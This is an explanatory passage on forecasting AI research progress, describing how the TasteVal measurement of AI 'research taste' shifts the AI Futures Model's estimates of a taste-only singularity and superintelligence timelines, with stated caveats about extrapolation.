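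OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* suggests basing shared thresholds on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. Measuring perplexity requires no human baseliners, so the result doesn't depend on who happens to take part in a study. But the proposal also calls for limits on how smart AI becomes "relative to people", and perplexity alone doesn't show how a model compares with people. Someone would still have to choose which people to compare it with and measure what they can do.

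### Typical and top researchers in forecasts

Forecasters need to know how quickly AI moves through the human range, from the typical researcher to the best. The AI Futures Model, a forecast by Kokotajlo, Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project, depends on this speed, for example. Jaffe and Sherburn report that its predictions are highly sensitive to how quickly AI's research taste (its judgment about problems and experiments) improves once AI has fully automated coding. Better taste speeds up research, which produces more capable AI with still better taste. If this feedback alone makes each doubling of research speed come faster than the last, the model's developers call it a "taste-only singularity".

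Jaffe and Sherburn replaced one of the model's assumptions with their own measurement. General capability in this calculation is a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Everything else follows parameters that Kokotajlo chose in August 2026:

| | Kokotajlo's assumption | TasteVal's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Index points for taste to double | About 8 | 4.6 |
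| Chance of a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median date for superintelligence | Mid-2030 | Late 2028 |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

Using the best expert as TasteVal's baseline has little effect on these numbers. If Jaffe and Sherburn had used the median expert, and that expert needed, say, four times as much computing time, every model's multiplier would be about four times as high. But their forecast uses the number of index points per doubling, which would stay the same.

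A forecast of how long AI will take to go from matching typical researchers to matching top ones depends on the gap between the two groups. If the best researchers have four times the taste of typical ones, AI's taste must double twice, which takes 16 index points at Kokotajlo's rate and 9.2 at TasteVal's. A wider gap means a longer period in which AI can do ordinary research but a lab still depends on its best staff.

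A second model that Jaffe and Sherburn examine suggests that this period could hold back self-sustaining progress. In the model, which Cunningham and colleagues published in 2026, the outcome depends on the return to researcher quality, which they estimate at between 0.15 and 0.3. With TasteVal's rate and a fully automated lab, AI research sustains itself if the return is above about 0.21. A lab that has automated its typical researchers but still pays its best ones could still spend a third of its research budget on people. In that case, AI research sustains itself only if the return is in the upper half of the estimated range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending.

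Both calculations assume that taste improves as fast in real AI research as it does on TasteVal's small tasks. The one based on the AI Futures Model also assumes that the parts of taste TasteVal leaves out, such as choosing which problems are worth solving, improve at the same rate. If the best researchers are better mainly because they choose better problems, AI could pass the best expert on TasteVal well before it can replace that person in a lab. Jaffe and Sherburn call their results naive extrapolations rather than forecasts. TasteVal and the AI Futures Model are also not fully independent, because three of the model's developers helped design TasteVal.
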